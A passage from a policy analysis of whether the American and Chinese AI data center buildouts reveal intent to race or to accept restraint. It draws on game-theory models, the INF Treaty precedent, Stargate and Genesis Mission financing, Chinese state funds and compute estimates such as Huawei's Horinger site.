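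But under the same formulas, a mutual pause is also easiest to sustain between evenly matched states. They can settle on one once the cost is above about 1.6. If one state is a 90% favorite, the weaker state will stop only once the cost is above about 3.7. Between 1.6 and 8.9, evenly matched states could either race or pause, depending on whether they trust each other. So Goldstein and Salib are right that parity makes a deal more attractive, but it also makes a race more likely if there is no deal.

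Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar when rivals can change speed at any time. In their model, two companies develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company is ahead of that research. Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. Pacing means that companies stay in step with safety research when they are level with each other. If one is ahead, it may go somewhat beyond what is safe and then pause while the other races to catch up.

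Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, rapid construction by the country that is behind would fit a plain race, but it would also fit both countries being prepared to hold back once they were level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players behave less safely when they fall behind, so waiting for the weaker side to catch up has its own dangers.

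Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have developed, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. As a remedy, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, that would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier to be worth joining, so even this form of cooperation would need an enormous amount of computing.

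### Building in order to bargain

A government might also build to have something to give up. The best-known precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which carried several warheads. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), American officials thought their existing forces were an adequate deterrent but agreed to respond in order to calm their European allies.

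In December 1979, NATO adopted its dual-track decision. The United States would offer Moscow negotiations on intermediate-range missiles while preparing to deploy its own Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. Talks began in November 1981 and made little progress. Most analysts thought Moscow was hoping that public opposition in the five host countries would stop the deployment. The first American missiles arrived anyway in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

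Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors in to check, sometimes at short notice.

The case for building weapons to bargain with is that Moscow refused to give up its missiles until it faced American ones. Bohlen and colleagues think the Soviet leadership eventually decided it would rather lose its whole force than live with the Pershings. They also doubt that Washington could repeat the success with shorter-range nuclear weapons, partly because it has no comparable bargaining chip. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker note in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021) that a Pershing II could reach its Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes. They quote Gorbachev, who wrote in his memoirs that the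 treaty "removed a pistol held to our head".

Historians disagree about how much credit the missiles deserve, a dispute Wittner describes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis made a similar argument. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denial is compatible with the remark about the pistol, since Gorbachev could have wanted the Pershings gone without having changed Soviet policy because of them.

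The timing partly supports both sides. The American missiles arrived in 1983, but the talks stayed suspended for 15 months. They began to succeed only after Gorbachev, who faced a failing economy and had doubts about military spending, came to power, and Reagan became more interested in arms reductions in his second term. Bohlen and colleagues list NATO's resolve and political change in Moscow among six reasons for the success. I think the deployment gave Gorbachev something to gain from a treaty, but it did not bring to power a Soviet leader who wanted one.

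The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Pershing missiles had no civilian use, so no company lost customers when they were given up, whereas data centers earn money, which gives people a reason to defend them. The superpowers could also give up their intermediate-range missiles because they kept their long-range ones. If ASI is as decisive as supporters of a race believe, a country that gave it up would have no comparable fallback if a rival cheated. And unlike a destroyed missile, a trained model can survive on a few copied drives after the data center closes.

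The most serious difference is that the bargaining chip might itself cause the disaster. NATO could deploy Pershing missiles for years without much risk that they would act on their own, but a state that built ASI in order to trade it away would already have risked losing control of it. This is less of a problem if the state bargains with data centers before using them for the most dangerous training runs, so the precedent fits computing capacity better than finished models.

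NATO also offered to negotiate in the same decision that started its buildup, four years before the first missiles arrived. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said which data centers or training runs it would give up, or what it would want in return. Either could be keeping an offer for private talks, but data centers and training runs have little bargaining value until the other side knows they are negotiable.

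## How much of the American buildout is the government's own choice

Reagan could trade away the Pershing missiles because they belonged to the American government. Most American data centers belong to companies, so Washington could offer to close them only if it compelled or paid their owners. Private spending is also weak evidence of a government's intentions, because the government gave up nothing to make it happen. An observer has to separate what Washington did from what companies did with its approval before drawing conclusions from the American buildout.

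### A private venture announced at the White House

Trump announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Fortune (2025) reports that he appeared with Altman, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison, and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Son said the partners would start with $100 billion and aim for $500 billion over four years. The partners later described the plan as 10 gigawatts of capacity. Son also said that AGI was coming very soon but was not the goal, and artificial superintelligence would come after it.

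OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the first equity funders. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took charge of operations. The American government is not one of the funders. The closest thing to state money is the investment from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, helped found.

The announcement also promises "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". An official in Beijing could reasonably take that as a sign that the project serves the government's aims. But a company that wants permits and goodwill from a new president has an obvious reason to write this.

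Companies had already started building Stargate when Trump endorsed it. Data Center Dynamics thought the first site was probably Oracle's project in Abilene, which Oracle leases from the developer Crusoe. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing land there at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement, while Biden was president.

The endorsement could still make restraint a little harder politically, because a president who has presented a project as a national triumph would look foolish if he later halted it.

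### Who owns, pays for and uses the sites

Abilene is by far the most advanced Stargate site. Epoch AI estimates that on November 1, 2026, it had 824 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Thirteen months earlier, it had 103 megawatts.

The last quarter of the 824 megawatts is partly a guess. Oracle said on September 10 it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of the earlier ones that the last two would open around the start of November. Three weeks after that date, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) still described the campus as nearly complete.

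Published figures for Abilene also differ because they measure different things. The 824-megawatt figure covers only the computing equipment, while the whole facility, including cooling and lighting, needs about 1.2 gigawatts. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* first estimated the site's total power at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved that to 0.3 gigawatts after Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running.

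Epoch AI describes seven American sites, all of which will run OpenAI's workloads. The power figures below are for whole facilities.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned power | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Running, probably in full (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2 GW | Roofing on the first building (April 2026) |
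| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Under construction, nothing running (July 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work (April 2026) |
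| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Up to 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

Epoch AI expects the five large unfinished sites to be complete at the end of 2028. At Milam, for instance, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects 857 megawatts of computing equipment costing $32.5 billion.

The seven sites total a little over 9 gigawatts, near the 10-gigawatt target, but they look likely to cost much less than the $500 billion headline figure. Computing equipment uses about 70% of a site's power, or roughly 6.3 gigawatts across the seven. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that comes to about $240 billion. Either the partners will spend the rest on later sites and replacement chips, or the headline figure was too high. Later sites now look likely, since *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports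 that in August 2026 OpenAI leased a single campus larger than the seven combined.

Private investors and lenders also carry most of the visible financial risk. Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, called it one of the most scrutinized financing arrangements around. Investors spent weeks in the autumn of 2026 asking how Oracle would pay for its side. Oracle raised about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt, then said the contract was fully funded. Its financing includes credit from its suppliers.

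SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (July 2026) described a possible loan guarantee on a scale usually associated with governments, but from a chip company. The federal government had already ruled out that role, at least in public. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop AI loans, then withdrew the remark, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

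Sacks's statement was not binding, and the government might change its mind if a company that much of the stock market depends on were about to collapse. But if the government wanted this capacity whether or not it was profitable, it could have offered a guarantee, and it said it would not.

### What Washington has supplied

The federal government has helped data centers mostly by making it easier to get permission to build. In January 2025, in the last week of his term, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which also offers federal land and speeds up environmental reviews for large data centers and the power lines and plants that serve them. Under Trump's order, the Commerce Department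 must also set up financial support for large projects, which could take the form of loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements.

An order that mentions loans is not a loan, so each kind of help needs checking against what followed.

In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists an announcement that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, had selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project at Savannah River. Only the government could have decided to lease that land, so Savannah River is better evidence of federal intentions than anything at Abilene. But selecting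 a contractor is an early step, and renting out spare land sacrifices little. Land ownership will matter more as campuses grow, because a company leasing ten gigawatts from another company needs little from the federal government unless the campus is on federal land.

In November 2025, the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The loan uses public credit to help a data center operator, and it equals about 3% of what Abilene cost.

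The 2025 budget law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so at the 21% corporate rate an owner with enough profit could cut that year's tax bill by up to $5.5 billion per gigawatt. The owner would otherwise have saved most of that tax in later years, so the real gain is much smaller. The deduction is probably the largest federal benefit data centers receive, but it may be the weakest evidence of what the government wants from AI, because it also covers equipment unrelated to AI, such as a bakery's ovens.

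The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each. Together they would be worth at most $800 million, less than 0.3% of the value of Oracle's contract with OpenAI.

States and towns make many of the decisions that delay a site or let it proceed. Epoch AI worked out Abilene's construction dates partly from an air permit application and filings with a Texas licensing agency. Lordstown has banned future data centers. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on the premises, at extra cost to the companies, because the federal government hasn't removed the wait for a grid connection.

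### What the Genesis order required

The federal government runs the Genesis Mission itself, so the program should be a better guide to federal intentions than Stargate. In the November 2025 order, the White House spoke of a race and gave the Energy Secretary a series of deadlines. He had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for AI and 90 days to identify the computing that the government and its industry partners already had. He was to choose the first data and models by day 120 and review laboratories where robots could run experiments by day 240. By day 270, or August 21, 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first version of the shared platform on at least one challenge. A report to the president was due after a year.

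The department published a list of 26 challenges on February 12, 2026, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). That was 20 days after the first deadline, but the order required only that the list reach the White House by then. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department has also unveiled the platform. The computing inventory, the laboratory review and the annual report are harder for outsiders to check, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish them. Deadlines like these do little to constrain a government, since nobody can punish it for missing one without knowing that it did.

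The order gives the Secretary 90 days to identify existing computers and any additional infrastructure that could help. It does not require him to build a large new AI data center.

### How much money Genesis has

The best-known figure is more than $5 billion, from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026), which reported "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. These include datasets and the use of research facilities as well as research awards and funding opportunities, so the $5 billion may not all be cash.

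AIP itemizes part of the total. The Energy Department announced over $250 million for research awards. The Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from 2027, and NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across several years. These come to about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion for other agencies and other kinds of support. The largest item, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year that had not yet started.

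Companies have added $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson, up from the $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July. Much of this is in kind. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. Microsoft promised $60 million, made up of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Credits cost a company less than their list price, and they introduce thousands of scientists to its products.

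The research awards are small by the standards of the AI industry. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects, and the total had reached 297 by October. The largest is due to receive $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear plants more cheaply, though according to the announcement, selection does not commit the department to paying. Twelve larger awards in October totaled $159 million, an average of about $13 million.

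Congress has been less willing than the White House to fund this work. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers, and both chambers rejected the request. In November, the Senate's appropriations committee proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Until Congress agrees on funding, the department is operating at the previous year's level. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

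Congress would probably have approved the $1.2 billion if it were set on winning a race at any price. But members routinely reject budget requests for reasons unrelated to China or safety, so neither their reluctance nor the White House's enthusiasm is evidence for or against restraint.

### Relabelled or diverted?

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that Genesis launched without additional funding and that the Energy Department appears to be "coloring all of its money as Genesis funding". His best evidence is a $320 million package from December 2025, most of which went to the national laboratories. The package includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing program that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has run since the 1980s.

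He makes a similar accusation about the $293 million that the department offered for research projects in March 2026. He believes the department took this money from the research budgets of its own program offices and then made them compete to get it back, but he cites no document to support this.

Lockwood is right that most of the money was old, though he goes too far when he suggests that all of it was. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the mission, says most of the funding for both rounds came from the department's regular appropriations or from money the laboratories can already spend at their discretion. The exception is the 2025 budget law, which provided $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the NNSA. Even if all $265 million went into the two rounds, it would cover only about 43% of their total. Congress also passed that law four months before Genesis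 existed.

Other critics make a more serious charge, that Genesis is taking money from other science. Almeida (2026), on the blog of a company that helps people find grants, reports that nuclear physicists learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had not asked for this cut. It had given the department's Office of Science $8.4 billion for the year, more than the administration requested, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. At a House hearing, members cited an article in *Nature* alleging that about $1.5 billion from the National Science Foundation (NSF) was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that the White House does not decide which NSF proposals get money and referred questions about allocation to the NSF, according to UIDP, an association that links universities with industry.

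In his interview with Zhang, Gil disputed the reports about his department. He has some support in the overall budget, since the Office of Science's total did not shrink, but the physicists object to how the department divided the money. The department's 2027 budget request openly proposes a trade of this kind. According to AIP, the request would cut mathematics and computing research, which the department justifies on the grounds that consolidating core research allows more investment elsewhere.

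The department spent nothing extra by relabeling SciDAC, so the change shows only that it wanted a bigger number to announce. Taking a third of the nuclear physicists' budget would be a real sacrifice, but it would show how much the department values AI as a scientific tool, not whether it wants more powerful general models.

### Does Genesis train frontier models?

Almost everything public about Genesis suggests that it applies AI to science and leaves frontier development to companies. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", or models for a single field such as materials or biology. The Department of Energy's October awards include a digital copy of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures, and faster calculations in particle physics. IFP notes that many of the challenges will need specially built models, but also that companies lead in developing AI for science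 and often have more computing, talent and money. Researchers get advanced general models through the mission's industry partners, which makes Genesis closer to a customer of the frontier companies than a competitor.

The government's AI computers are also small compared with the Abilene site. Lockwood lists Lux, at Oak Ridge, and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with about 10,000 AI chips each, and calls both modest. Abilene has about 50,000 in each of its eight buildings. Gil has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press.

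A third machine, Solstice, is a partial exception. Nvidia said in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would make it about a quarter of Abilene's full size, or as large as Abilene was at the start of 2026. That is enough to train a very capable general model. Solstice's stated purpose is science, but as with any data center, its chips could be used for something else.

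Some parts of Genesis would worry a rival even if Genesis never trained a frontier model. One challenge the White House announced in July is to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Another is to develop more efficient chips, partly for AI computing, which could help the companies that train frontier models advance AI faster. Neither would be a reason to refuse a verified limit on the largest training runs, because scientists could go on designing enzymes, reactors and warheads with models below the limit.

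The $5 billion for Genesis is also only one hundredth of Stargate's announced $500 billion. Both figures are partly promises, so it helps to compare Genesis with something that exists. At Epoch AI's prices, $5 billion would pay for about one and a quarter of the eight buildings at Abilene. The Senate committee's $468 million would pay for about 12 megawatts of data center capacity, or 1.5% of the site. If Beijing wants to know how much Washington is spending to advance the frontier, Genesis accounts for very little of that spending.

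### What Washington allowed

Governments are also responsible for what they permit, and Washington has allowed all of Stargate.

It's less clear that anyone in Washington had a simple way to refuse. Federal agencies do not license training runs, and OpenAI needed no AI-specific federal permit for the Abilene site. In July 2026, members of the House unveiled what a headline in AIP's newsletter called an AI "kill switch" bill, which suggests that they thought the government lacked one. But Congress can pass laws and a president can ask for them. A government determined to hold back regardless of what China did would have sought the power to do so, so Washington's permission for the buildout is good evidence against unilateral restraint.

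The US government's willingness to let companies build is much weaker evidence about conditional restraint, and so is the construction itself. Governments often let companies build simply by making no decision. Washington could still stop its companies by law if it got a deal it wanted, though the owners would probably sue and ask for compensation.

Trump's decision to drop a reporting requirement for AI companies bears more directly on whether Washington would accept a verified limit. In October 2023, Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, along with any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day before he announced Stargate. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene can now perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, about 20 times the old reporting threshold.

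The reporting rule set no limits, but it would have given Washington the start of an official list of the sites and training runs that an agreement with China would have to cover. Barnett recommends this kind of easy groundwork, so the repeal is stronger evidence than many gigawatts of private construction. It is still well short of proof, because the administration's stated complaint was that Biden's policy burdened American companies, and officials who thought so could have repealed the rule without considering an agreement with China at all.

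## How much of the Chinese buildout is the state's, and whether it aims at the frontier

The US government has mostly left the buildout to companies, while the Chinese government finances chipmakers, controls the telecom operators that own about a third of the country's data center capacity, and is planning a national computing network. Chinese spending could therefore reveal more about a government's intentions than American spending does. But the headline figures, which run to trillions of yuan, include both money the state has provided and money officials expect others to spend, and some of it appears in more than one announcement.

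### Three funds, one of them inside another

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in chip companies. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) for a third phase in May 2024. *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) reports that the Ministry of Finance has the largest stake in the third phase, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. This is plainly state money, but the totals are commitments to the fund and don't show how many working factories it has produced.

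The Big Fund's third phase is about the size of the American CHIPS Act, which offered $53 billion in incentives to companies that make chips in the United States. The fund dates from 2014, years before anyone was training large language models, so its existence is weak evidence that China is aiming at frontier AI. Its results have been mixed. SMIC, which the fund supported, made an advanced chip for Huawei's phones that surprised the Biden administration. But in 2022, China's corruption watchdog announced investigations into the head of the fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments.

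The National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in 2025, with 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years, an average of 4.6 billion yuan (about $640 million) a year. Its managers are supposed to "invest early, invest small" in computing, algorithms, data and applications, and to follow progress in robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world.

Almost none of the national AI fund's money was new. The third phase of the Big Fund supplied 60 billion of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The two funds together total a little over 344 billion yuan, not 404 billion, because the 60 billion should be counted only once. The government had raised that 60 billion for chips and could now spend it on AI more broadly.

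The third instrument is a state venture capital guidance fund, which the head of China's economic planning agency announced in March 2025. He said it would attract $138 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan, over 20 years. According to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, the money is to come from local governments and private firms, and AI is only one of the technologies the fund will support. The $138 billion is therefore what officials hope to attract, and it averages $6.9 billion a year across all those technologies. Local governments also have their own AI funds, including one of 100 billion yuan in Beijing, and adding these to the national figure could count the same local money twice.

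### What became of the 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend a much larger sum, about 2 trillion yuan, on data centers over five years. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would be additional.

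Bloomberg's unnamed sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) added that the number was 18 months old. In January 2025, three Chinese agencies had issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, and officials projected that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. That projection covered both public and private investment, whereas Bloomberg described mainly state money. If the draft plan Bloomberg reported grew out of the earlier projection, the state's share could be well under 2 trillion yuan.

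The official number has since doubled. On July 31, a spokesperson for the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030. But the spokesperson said this development relies mainly on investment by enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September, the industry ministry published a five-year plan that puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030. The two figures probably overlap heavily, so adding them would overstate the total. Neither announcement made the draft reported by Bloomberg a state budget.

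| Program | Amount | Who pays | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | Finance ministry, state banks, other state investors | From 2024 | Committed |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan | The Big Fund's third phase | 13 years from 2025 | Committed, but already in the row above |
| State venture guidance fund | About 1 trillion yuan | Local governments and private firms | 20 years from 2025 | Expected |
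| Data center plan reported by Bloomberg | About 2 trillion yuan | Mainly government bonds and state funds | Five years | Draft |
| NDRC forecast for computing networks | 4 trillion yuan | Mainly enterprises | 2026 to 2030 | Expected |

"Enterprises" includes state-owned ones such as China Mobile, so the forecast doesn't show how much private companies will pay, but they could easily pay most of it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. At that pace they would spend $80 billion a year, about two thirds of the yearly average in the NDRC forecast. Some of that money will go abroad or on other things, but the total leaves out ByteDance, TikTok's owner,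 which spends more than any of them.

Even the larger forecast averages only about $118 billion a year, while Trivium China expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $760 billion in 2026. Lower construction costs in China narrow that gap a little.

### A network for sharing computers

Under the "six networks" framework of April 2026, the government's main plan for computing is to connect data centers across the country. The layout has eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate data centers with electricity supply. More than 70 transmission corridors already link the hubs and other important regions, and a national platform lets companies buy computing from over 200 providers. Xinhua reports more than 10,000 business users.

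One reason for the network is that computing is cheaper in the north and west. Inner Mongolia sells renewable electricity at about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and its climate is cold enough to cool data centers naturally for nearly ten months a year. Data from there takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing. Another reason is the shortage of advanced chips. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) explains that pooling capacity across provinces keeps more of the existing chips in use.

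A network like this is better suited to using AI than to training frontier models. A hospital in Shanghai can send scans to Inner Mongolia and barely notice the delay. Chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier on one campus than between provinces. But the layout doesn't rule out frontier training, because one of the hubs could contain a campus big enough for it.

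State ownership of data centers is also a poor guide to who uses them. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. State telecom operators had most of the Chinese market in the 2010s and still own a third of the capacity. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the national total and rents nearly all of it. A state operator's tenant may be a private company training a chatbot.

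The operators' role may grow again. China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data parks and has more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers under contract, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That equals more than a quarter of today's national capacity, but it may be years from running.

All these estimates are rough. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They also describe high vacancy rates alongside a shortage of capacity suitable for AI, because developers built many of the older sites for other customers. Some of the buildout is empty space, which is weak evidence of a coordinated push toward any goal.

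### Converting the official figure

At the end of June 2026, China's "intelligent computing" capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year, according to the industry ministry. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the conversion is:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

This holds only if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the same machine can have several ratings. Neither Xinhua nor China Daily states which rating the ministry used, and Chinese practice has varied. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) notes that China's national target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit operations.

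| If the ministry counts | One H100 does about | China's total would equal |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 2 × 10¹⁵ per second | 1.1 million H100s |
| 16-bit operations | 1 × 10¹⁵ per second | 2.2 million H100s |
| Standard 32-bit operations | 6.7 × 10¹³ per second | 33 million H100s |

Chip sales help narrow down which reading is right. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's sales come to roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. This makes the 32-bit reading absurd. The 8-bit reading looks low, since it leaves only about 0.2 million H100-equivalents for all the Nvidia chips in China and all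 the chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors combined.

The growth rate points the other way. A 177% rise implies a total of about 789 EFLOPS a year earlier. If both totals are in 16-bit terms, China would have added 1.4 million H100-equivalents in twelve months, more than all the Ascend chips in the sales estimate. Other suppliers may have provided the difference, or the ministry may have counted existing capacity it had previously missed. It announced the latest total at the same conference where it said it could now monitor computing capacity nationwide.

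A fair range is therefore 1.1 to 2.2 million, or one to two times the estimated capacity of the Abilene site in Texas. The figure is a theoretical maximum, and it doesn't show how many of the chips are in use or how many are modern enough to help train a leading model.

The ministry's target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 40% a year, far slower than the 177% it has just reported. Either officials expect to beat the target, or they expect chips to become harder to get.

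### Horinger and the shortage of chips

One of China's largest AI data centers is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where satellite images show that builders cleared villages for it. Huawei owns its chips. Cottier and Bye studied the site for Epoch AI by measuring the cooling equipment on the roofs. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Of the four finished buildings that remained, three were running by August 2026. One sign of activity was the colored smears that moving fans leave in satellite images.

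Cottier and Bye then estimated which Huawei chips were available to fill the Horinger buildings, allowing four months between sale and installation. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye also searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

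The main limit on China's buildout is the supply of chips, not electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 kilowatts at Abilene by the same calculation. China has plenty of power to run these less efficient chips, but it can't get enough of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia.

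More money would not quickly close that gap. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories make more, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Horinger should reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

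The small size of Chinese sites is therefore not evidence of restraint, even though Beijing has made its own chip shortage somewhat worse by turning away some Nvidia chips.

China has some choice about where it puts its chips. Official figures put Horinger's share at about 4% to 7% of the national total. If Beijing cared above all about training the largest model, it could try to gather far more chips in one place. It hasn't done so, which fits a policy of spreading AI widely. But this is limited evidence, because the chips have many owners and different types are hard to combine in one training run.

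Chinese companies also get computing abroad, where the state's building plans matter less. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that Chinese use of foreign cloud services equaled about 1 million H100s that year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent capacity abroad equal to between 45% and 91% of the official total for the whole country. Looking only at Beijing's network could therefore miss a good part of the computing Chinese laboratories use.

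### Adoption or the frontier?

Most official announcements are about putting AI to use. A 2025 guideline from the State Council, China's cabinet, sets targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The industry ministry wants small companies to get computing through "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks". A senior engineer at a government research academy, quoted by China Daily, said that policy attention had shifted from building facilities to whether businesses could use them. Bloomberg's sources likewise described the network as a way to spread AI through health care, transport and city management.

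The spending is also partly economic stimulus. Xinhua links the six networks to expanding domestic demand and stabilizing growth. The NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes over the same five years, a trillion more than in computing. A government could want all this spending without caring who trains the most powerful model.

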